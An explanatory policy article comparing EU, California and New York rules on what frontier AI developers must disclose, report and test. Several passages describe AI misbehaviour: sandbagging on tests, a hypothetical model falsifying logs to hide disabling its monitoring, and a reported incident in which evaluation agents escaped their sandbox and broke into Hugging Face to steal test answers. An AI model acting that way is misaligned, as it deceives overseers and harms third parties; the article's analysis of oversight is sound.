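- For material they collected from the web, they give the names of their crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
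- They state whether they used data from their own users, and name any model on the market that produced synthetic data for them.

Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for the models that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released since the duty began that August, although all three had signed the code. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none.

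The number of public summaries rose around the time the Commission gained the power to impose fines. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries on 7 August. By early December, the group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 from 28 providers. It also listed 46 models that the researchers believed needed a summary but could not find one for, including 14 from Google and several from OpenAI and Anthropic. IBM, Writer, ServiceNow and Almawave had models on this second list and no summaries for any of their models.

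These figures do not give a compliance rate. The researchers compiled their own list of models, one summary can lawfully cover several models, and the researchers found some summaries only by accident. A missing entry may mean that the provider broke the law or that it published the summary on an obscure help page.

The group also grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using its own method. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries mostly received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Smaller projects such as Pleias, a French start-up, and the Swiss AI Initiative received the best grades, which shows that a provider can complete the template well. But both set out to train on openly available data, so they had less to keep secret.

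The web section matters most for checking a summary because website owners keep their own records. A newspaper's server logs show which crawlers visited, when, and what they copied. The newspaper can compare the summary with those logs if the provider names its crawler, and can look for its own site if the provider lists the main domains. A site missing from the list may fall outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted sites, but they don't have to, and the AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work. In August, AIAL reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled and that some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers.

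## What more must providers of the most capable models report in the EU?

Providers of models with systemic risk must prepare all the documents that Article 53 of the AI Act requires, and Article 55 adds four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

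The second section of Annex XI adds to the first section's list of what the technical file must contain. The provider must describe its evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria and metrics. Where relevant, it must also describe its adversarial testing, any further training that adapted the model, and how the system's software components work together. A description of a test still contains much less information than the test's transcripts.

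Providers that sign the European Commission's code of practice also agree, under its safety and security chapter, to give the AI Office two documents without waiting for a request. The Safety and Security Framework describes the company's general procedures and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. In the Model Report, the company explains how it applied those procedures to a particular model and why it decided to release it.

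### What goes into a Model Report

Every signatory must assess whether its model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out large-scale cyberattacks, or manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also assess whether humans could lose the ability to direct the model or shut it down. It must look for other risks too, such as those to public health or democratic processes, but it decides for itself which of them its model poses.

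| Measure | What the signatory provides |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | A description of the model, its behaviour and its uses; the principles it should follow; the topics it should refuse; and its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a user types anything |
| 7.2 | The reasons why the risks are acceptable, the safety margin, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, and how the company made its decision |
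| 7.3 | The risk analysis, all relevant evaluation results, the safeguards and their limits, security measures, and plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 | Reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outside evaluator took part |
| 7.5 | Developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient design or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow |

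Measure 7.2 is useful because it makes a provider state in advance what would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. Suppose a provider admits that its model could help with nerve agents but considers the risk acceptable because a filter blocks such requests. It would also have to say what would defeat this argument, such as a widely shared trick for getting past the filter. If the trick appeared, Measure 7.6 would require an updated report. If the provider didn't send one, an official who read about the trick in the news could ask why.

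For each evaluation, Measure 7.3 requires providers to report the tasks, the scoring method, the results and, where relevant, a comparison with human performance. They must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. They must describe the limits of their safeguards, for example that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

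The security part sets one of the chapter's few fixed standards. Signatories must plan for hostile insiders and for attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A signatory doesn't need these protections for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

### Five samples from each evaluation

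Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to help others interpret the results independently. A sample might be a question and its answer, or the full record of an AI agent's attempt to break into a test network.

Five samples reveal little about rare failures. If a share *p* of the outputs are failures, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one is

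1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a 3% failure rate, an official who checks five samples has a 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%, chance of seeing at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take 99 samples, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.97) ≈ 98.4.

| Share of outputs that are failures | Chance that five samples include one or more | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
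| 3% | 14% | 99 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |

In the earlier example of a nerve agent test, chemists found usable help in 9 of 1,200 answers. Five samples would include one of those nine less than 4% of the time. An official would have to read about 340 of the answers for a 95% chance of finding one. (The formula gives 398, but it assumes an unlimited supply of answers.)

Five samples are much better for finding faults in the test itself. If a broken tool stopped the model from finishing half its tasks, five samples would almost certainly include one of those runs. An official reading it would learn that the broken tool, not a lack of ability, caused the low score.

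The provider draws the samples, and the chapter does not require it to prove that the draw was random. A provider with a 3% failure rate would have little reason to cheat, since an honest draw of five outputs usually contains no failures. If half the outputs were failures, a dishonest provider could keep redrawing until it got five without failures. This would take 32 attempts on average, which a computer could make in almost no time. An official could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all the outputs and choosing which numbers to sample.

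The AI Office can ask for more samples, and signatories must then provide a "sufficiently large number". The chapter gives no figure, and the right number depends on what the AI Office wants to know. With a 3% failure rate, 99 samples would probably include at least one failure, but measuring the rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 samples.

Signatories must also provide any records that materially help to explain a risk, even if they were not in the random sample. That should include a striking failure that staff noticed, although the company decides what is material.

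### How good the tests must be

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets standards for evaluations. Results must be accurate for the test conditions. This may require a large sample or graders who don't know which version of the model wrote an answer. Results must also be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and be reproducible, meaning other researchers could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

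The chapter lists examples of how a signatory may demonstrate reproducibility, including successful repetition by an independent party, secure release of the test data and code to the AI Office, and use of publicly available tools. Either of the first two would give officials something close to the unit-test records that NASA requires its projects to keep. But these are only examples, so the chapter does not require every provider to hand over a complete test that someone else could run.

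Testers must also try hard to bring out the model's abilities, which the chapter calls "model elicitation". They must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and they must give it at least the tools it will have in ordinary use. The developer ran the nerve agent test with web search switched off, so that test alone would be inadequate for a chatbot that can search the web. A low count of usable answers, even if accurate for the test, could understate the danger when the model has web search.

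A model may also hide what it can do by performing worse on purpose, for example after detecting a test, which is known as sandbagging. Signatories must use techniques that minimise this risk, but nobody can be certain that they have removed it.

Testers need relevant expertise, enough computing power and enough time. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, testers should also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because otherwise they may measure how often the model refuses rather than what it can do.

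### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must have the model tested by independent external evaluators as well as by their own staff. "Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The definition does not specify whether a large fee from the company would make an evaluator financially dependent.

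A provider can go without outside evaluators in two situations. One is when it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the absence of outside evaluators in the Model Report, but it may still release the model.

The other is that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the provider must have no reason to expect a material increase in risk. This makes sense for a smaller, weaker version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But a provider may also compare the new model with one that reached the market before the code appeared in July 2025, if it knows enough about the older model and has no reasonable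 grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The older model does not need to have a Model Report.

Measure 7.4 requires signatories to give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, while letting the evaluators control publication. Signatories must also describe the access and resources the evaluators had, or have the evaluators send this information directly to the AI Office. Direct reporting is better evidence because evaluators can tell the regulator themselves if, for example, they had only two days with the model.

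After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The evaluators' published findings can give the public evidence from a source other than the provider. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

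### Deadlines, updates and incidents

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they put the model on the market. They may remove information only if national security law requires it. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a company can release a model before any official has read its report.

The signatory can also submit the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must meanwhile send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in risk. The interim report does not have to include the evaluation results, so a model could be in use for three weeks before the AI Office received the evidence for those reasons.

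Signatories must update the report when something materially undermines their case for accepting the risk. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. They must also update the reports for their most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed, they will release a more capable one within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Each update must have a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed.

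Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines, which run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
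| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model contributed. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. Signatories keep these records for at least five years.

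Incident reports have an advantage over test results as evidence because investigators can compare the AI developer's account with the records that a power company or hospital keeps of what happened.

### What signatories keep and what they publish

Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, its evaluations and its safeguards, and provide them when the AI Office asks. They must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. It covers many of the same topics as the second section of Annex XI.

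These providers must also keep track of their main risk decisions and their reasons for choosing any particular method they rely on to comply. They may leave this material in emails, meeting notes and other files until the AI Office asks for it. The measure does not require anyone to sign for a test result or preserve every transcript. A provider would need the transcripts to answer a later request for more samples, but the chapter does not set a period for keeping them.

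Measure 10.2 requires less disclosure to the public. Signatories must publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. A published summary must give a high-level account of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but it does not have to include the five samples. Signatories do not have to publish a summary for models that count as similarly safe or safer.

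### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had reported 26 early signatories. The European Commission's FAQ explains that the safety and security chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is not the number of companies that owe the AI Office a Model Report.

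xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. It has promised to send Model Reports but must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta later accepted a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026), but that code does not cover Model Reports.

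The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, and none of them was on the September list. Article 55 still applies to any of them that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. But a company that has not signed the code has not promised to provide five samples or follow the code's rules on outside evaluators.

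Companies have practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Google signed despite its concern that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe (Google, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*).

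### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The chapter leaves the most important standard to the signatory. For each of the four listed risks, the signatory defines its own risk tiers, decides which are acceptable and explains why. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If the model reaches the highest tier, the signatory must add a higher one.

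There is a good case for leaving companies this freedom. The chapter's preamble describes the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and encourages companies to find better ones. A test written into the code in July 2025 would have been designed for the models of that time. If its questions were public, they could also end up in training data, so a high score might show only that a model had seen the answers.

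The experts who chaired the drafting wanted regular revisions instead. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they suggested a review about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. Their examples of the most advanced models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies had released more capable models well before a two-year review would have been due.

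Critics worry that the companies have too much control over what they assess and report. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei and Artigas, 2025) objected to an earlier draft of the code that left the assessment of some risks voluntary. Brando Benifei had helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas for EU governments. The final code requires companies to search for a wider range of risks, but it specifies only four that every signatory must assess.

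In November 2026 three policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

The argument about outdated tests is convincing for test methods but weaker for the limit on acceptable risk. A regulator could limit how much a model may help an untrained person make a nerve agent, and let companies change the test questions as models improve. Setting that limit would be difficult, and experts might disagree about it for years. But it is difficult for companies too, and two companies can reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

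The chapter makes it harder to move a limit secretly. A signatory must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Later versions must be dated and explain the changes. If a company raised its limit from 10 usable answers to 12, an official could compare the date of the change with the date of the test. But the company may already have seen its test results when it confirms the Framework, and the chapter does not expressly apply the two-week minimum to later updates.

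The chapter is also meant to separate risk management from the pressure to release a product. One way to comply with Commitment 8 is to put an executive with no responsibility for research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. This arrangement resembles the Navy's, except that the chapter does not expressly give the risk executive a veto. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist.

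### The five questions applied to a Model Report

A Model Report combines test results with an argument for releasing the model, and the five questions from the submarine comparison have very different answers for each.

| Question | Test results | Argument that the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Does it state a specific fact? | Yes, with the tasks and scoring method | Partly; the estimate of risk may be a word such as "moderate" |
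| Can it pass or fail a requirement? | Yes, but the company defines the tiers | Yes, but the company sets the criteria |
| Does someone keep the underlying data? | A detailed description for ten years; no set period for transcripts | The company keeps track of key decisions and its reasons for some methods |
| Can anyone else check it? | The AI Office can request more samples, and outside evaluators usually run their own tests | The AI Office receives the full argument; the public may get a summary |
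| What if it is false or missing? | Officials could compare a false score with the transcripts | Officials would find it hard to prove that a judgement was false |

Because the code is voluntary, breaking a commitment in it is not an offence in itself, and the consequences of a false statement also depend on the Act. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches Article 55 or gives misleading information in response to a formal request. A false statement in a Model Report could help prove such a breach.

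Officials can find a false result only if they have enough time and expertise to examine the samples. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. If each report covered 20 evaluations, the reports for 100 models would contain at least 10,000 samples, and reading all of them would still reveal little about failures that occur once in a thousand attempts.

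## What must developers publish and report in California and New York?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which covers the whole company, and a transparency report on each new model. Developers also send the states short confidential reports about serious incidents and about risks from models used internally. Neither state requires developers to submit test samples.

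The two laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original text and replaced it with one modelled closely on California's.

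### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in both laws depend on one definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
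- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition is narrower than the EU's list of systemic risks. It doesn't mention the manipulation of large populations, which every signatory of the EU code must assess. If a gang directed a model step by step through a cyberattack, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because people were overseeing it. Dangerous information from a model doesn't count if anyone could find it in a similar form elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

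### The ten subjects of a framework

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that covers ten subjects:

1. How the framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices
2. The thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. The safeguards that the developer applies after assessing a model against those thresholds
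4. How it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. Its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. When it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. Cybersecurity for the weights of unreleased models
8. How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
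9. The internal governance that ensures people follow these procedures
10. How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

None of these items sets a standard that a model must meet. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore write under the fifth subject that it does not use third parties.

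California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each listed subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail how" the developer "handles" each one. A company that wrote "we consider outside testing case by case" would have described an approach, but New York's wording would presumably also require it to explain who decides, which models outsiders test and what access they get.

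Lawyers disagree about whether the difference matters. The Wiley Rein alert describes the language as the same, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two framework requirements identical. But the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that New York's final text requires plans to detail how developers will handle risks. No court has decided how much detail is enough, since the Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. New York's attorney general, unlike California's, can at least cite the word "detail" to argue against a vague framework.

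The sixth subject gives developers some control over when they have to report. Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as substantially modified only if further training adds at least 10% to its original compute. A smaller update that made the model much better at virology would not need a new transparency report under that rule. A regulator could argue that the rule was unreasonable, but neither law defines "substantially modified."

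### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Before these laws existed, developers that published frameworks could usually break their promises without breaking the law. Now a large frontier developer must comply with its framework, and the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release, it breaks the law by skipping the test. The legislature did not have to decide which tests were appropriate, and the company can change its methods as models change.

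Letting companies choose what they promise weakens the requirement. A company can write "we may invite outside experts," which is nearly impossible to violate. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires little, since a developer need only adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, shows that compliance can depend on how a developer words its framework. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred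 together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without supervision. A court would have to interpret the wording before it could decide whether OpenAI had complied.

A promise to publish a document is easier to check than some others, because a reader doesn't need access to the developer's files. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a September 2026 complaint by the Midas Project. It alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models.

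Developers can also change their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, though neither law requires the justification to be a good one. Suppose a company's limit is 10 usable answers in the nerve agent test, and a new model gives 11. On 1 March the company raises the limit to 12, and on 2 March it releases the model. It has until 31 March to publish the new limit. An official might argue that the old limit still applied on 2 March because it was the only one the company had published, but neither law settles the point.

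### The two layers of a transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report has seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

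Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow their framework for that model.

The San Francisco laboratory from the earlier example has revenue below the limit, so it has to publish only the seven basic items, which would fit on half a page and include no safety tests. If the conglomerate bought it, the laboratory would have to publish the four summaries with its next release once the combined revenue counted for the preceding calendar year, even if the model's risks were the same.

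Both laws let a developer put all this information in a system card or model card instead of a separate document. A false statement about catastrophic risk in the card can now break the law. Both laws leave the format to the developer, so readers may find it hard to compare two companies' results. California's law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practices in these reports but doesn't require them to.

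A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as release if the main purpose is to evaluate or develop it. A model used only inside the company doesn't need a report, however capable it is.

California has a separate training data law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post documentation about their training data. xAI challenged the law in December 2025, arguing that it destroys trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

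### What developers may black out

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The five-year period for keeping redacted information is the only storage period in either law for safety information, and it covers only information that a developer redacts. If a company drafts a report stating that chemists found usable help in 9 of 1,200 answers and then blacks out the numbers, it must keep the numbers for five years. If it writes "the results were within our limits" from the start, it has nothing to redact, so the duty doesn't apply. The duty doesn't cover the 1,200 answers or the chemists' marks in either case. New York's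 original RAISE Act would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, but the amended version dropped that requirement.

The retention rule may therefore encourage developers to write less. When a developer redacts a figure, readers can see that it exists and an official can ask for it specifically, which isn't possible if the developer writes a vague sentence instead.

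### Confidential summaries of internal use

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that the stronger models laboratories run internally sometimes have fewer safeguards than their public products. Every three months, large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. California's summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and New York's will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

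A California developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. In New York, the office must agree to the schedule. The public can't obtain the summaries from either state through a public records request.

Both laws require a summary of "any assessment", but neither sets minimum requirements for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a duty gives companies a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous. The framework partly addresses this problem, since it must cover internal use and the developer must comply with it. A company that promises a full assessment every quarter has to carry one out, but neither law requires it to make that promise.

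The states also differ on who else may read the summaries. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. SB 53 expressly lets officials share incident reports and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention these summaries. It also requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena object to restrictions like this because federal agencies may be best placed to act on evidence about national security. Narayan proposes that states share safety reports confidentially through an existing platform for financial regulation.

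### Which incidents developers must report

Both laws define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

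The first three require actual harm, which excludes many events that a regulator would want to know about. Some invented cases show where the limits fall:

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A rival steals a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A model attacks a bank's computers without human oversight and causes $400 million in damage | Probably not | The damage is below $1 billion |
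| A nerve agent made with a model's expert help seriously injures 12 people | Probably not | A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 people |
| An AI agent escapes its developer's control and restarts a factory machine, breaking a worker's arm | Yes | Loss of control caused bodily injury |
| A model doing routine programming falsifies a log to hide that it switched off its monitoring | Perhaps | The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
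| A model does the same in a test designed to see whether it would | No | The definition excludes such tests |

The second and third cases are uncertain because a lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk had partly materialised, but the first is much clearer. Under the EU's code, a signatory would have to report the same theft within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

An incident in July 2026 tested the definition. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, they used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700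 agents joined the attack.

Nobody was physically hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena examine whether its conditions were met. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass the test with stolen answers, but public accounts did not make clear whether they had tried to hide what they did. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion for tests arguably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the financial harm was limited and the attack was far from one that would kill 50 people.

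At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of Cal OES said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned about it from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, none of which triggered the California law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In a later lawsuit under other laws, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury.

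There is a reasonable case for limiting what developers must report. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every attempt, officials would have far too much to read. But a rule covering any model that enters an outside company's computers without permission would have included the Hugging Face attack but not every attempt to cheat. The law's demanding definition is also hard to justify when the reports are so short.

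An incident report must give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. It does not have to explain how the model escaped, how long staff took to notice or whether there had been earlier warnings. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Signatories of the EU code, by contrast, must eventually submit an analysis of the root cause.

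New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. If a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 that an agent it lost control of has injured someone, it must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 16 February. New York's period can also start earlier, because it runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

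Members of the public can also report incidents. The states keep individual reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised, combined information each year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

### False and misleading statements

Both laws forbid every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented or complied with their framework. The ban also applies outside the required documents, so it could cover a blog post or an executive's interview. It doesn't cover false statements about other subjects, such as the languages a model supports.

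A statement can mislead even if every word in it is true. A company might write that "outside experts tested the model for biological risks" when the experts had two days to test a version that refused most of their questions. Readers would probably assume the testing was much better than that.

The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company reports usable help in 9 of 1,200 answers, then learns that a software fault had hidden 40 other answers from the chemists. The exception would probably protect the company if staff had run sensible checks and found no problem, but probably not if the company had ignored an engineer's warning that answers were missing. If nobody had checked, the company might have sincerely believed the figure but still have acted unreasonably.

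The person who discovers a mistake will often be an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about something they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who knew that a published score didn't match the test logs could use either route. The RAISE Act has no such protection.

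Civil penalties under both laws apply only to large frontier developers. A San Francisco laboratory with $300 million in revenue would break SB 53 by lying about a catastrophic risk, but the attorney general could not seek a penalty under it.

### Where the two states differ

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | No express limit to models in California | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
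| Universities | No express exemption | Exempts academic research at accredited institutions in the state |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail how" it "handles" each subject |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement at least every two years |
| Rulemaking | Cal OES can accept federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute | The new office can also write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication duties |
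| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

A large frontier developer must register in New York if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. When registering, it must give its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but it does not have to list its models or describe their risks. It must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the new office, DIGIT, had opened registration ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline.

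The office must publish a list of the companies that register. The list is useful because outsiders often can't tell which companies have crossed the compute threshold. In Europe, the AIAL researchers had to compile their own list of models before they could look for missing summaries. New York's list will name companies rather than models, but anyone will be able to check whether each company has published a framework.

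New York's rulemaking power could make a larger difference over time. The Act suggests the office might require developers to submit their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. It doesn't mention test logs, although the power extends to other information that would "facilitate safety and transparency". In California, the legislature would have to change the law to add similar duties. New York may also make some changes through legislation. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second Act that would give regulators more power to scrutinise how companies develop models and require independent audits.

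### The least a developer can publish

Suppose that a large frontier developer publishes this transparency report, along with its web address and an email address for questions:

> We released Heron 2 on 3 March 2027. It writes text in English and Spanish and is for general office work. Customers may not use it to break the law. We assessed the model for the four catastrophic risks in our framework and found all of them within our limits. An outside firm took part in one of the four assessments. Our risk committee reviewed the results before release, as our framework requires.

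The report arguably complies with both laws. It contains all seven basic items and about a sentence for each of the four summaries, and neither law sets a minimum length or requires a score, a sample or the name of the outside firm. An official might still argue that a sentence is too short to be a summary, especially of four risk assessments.

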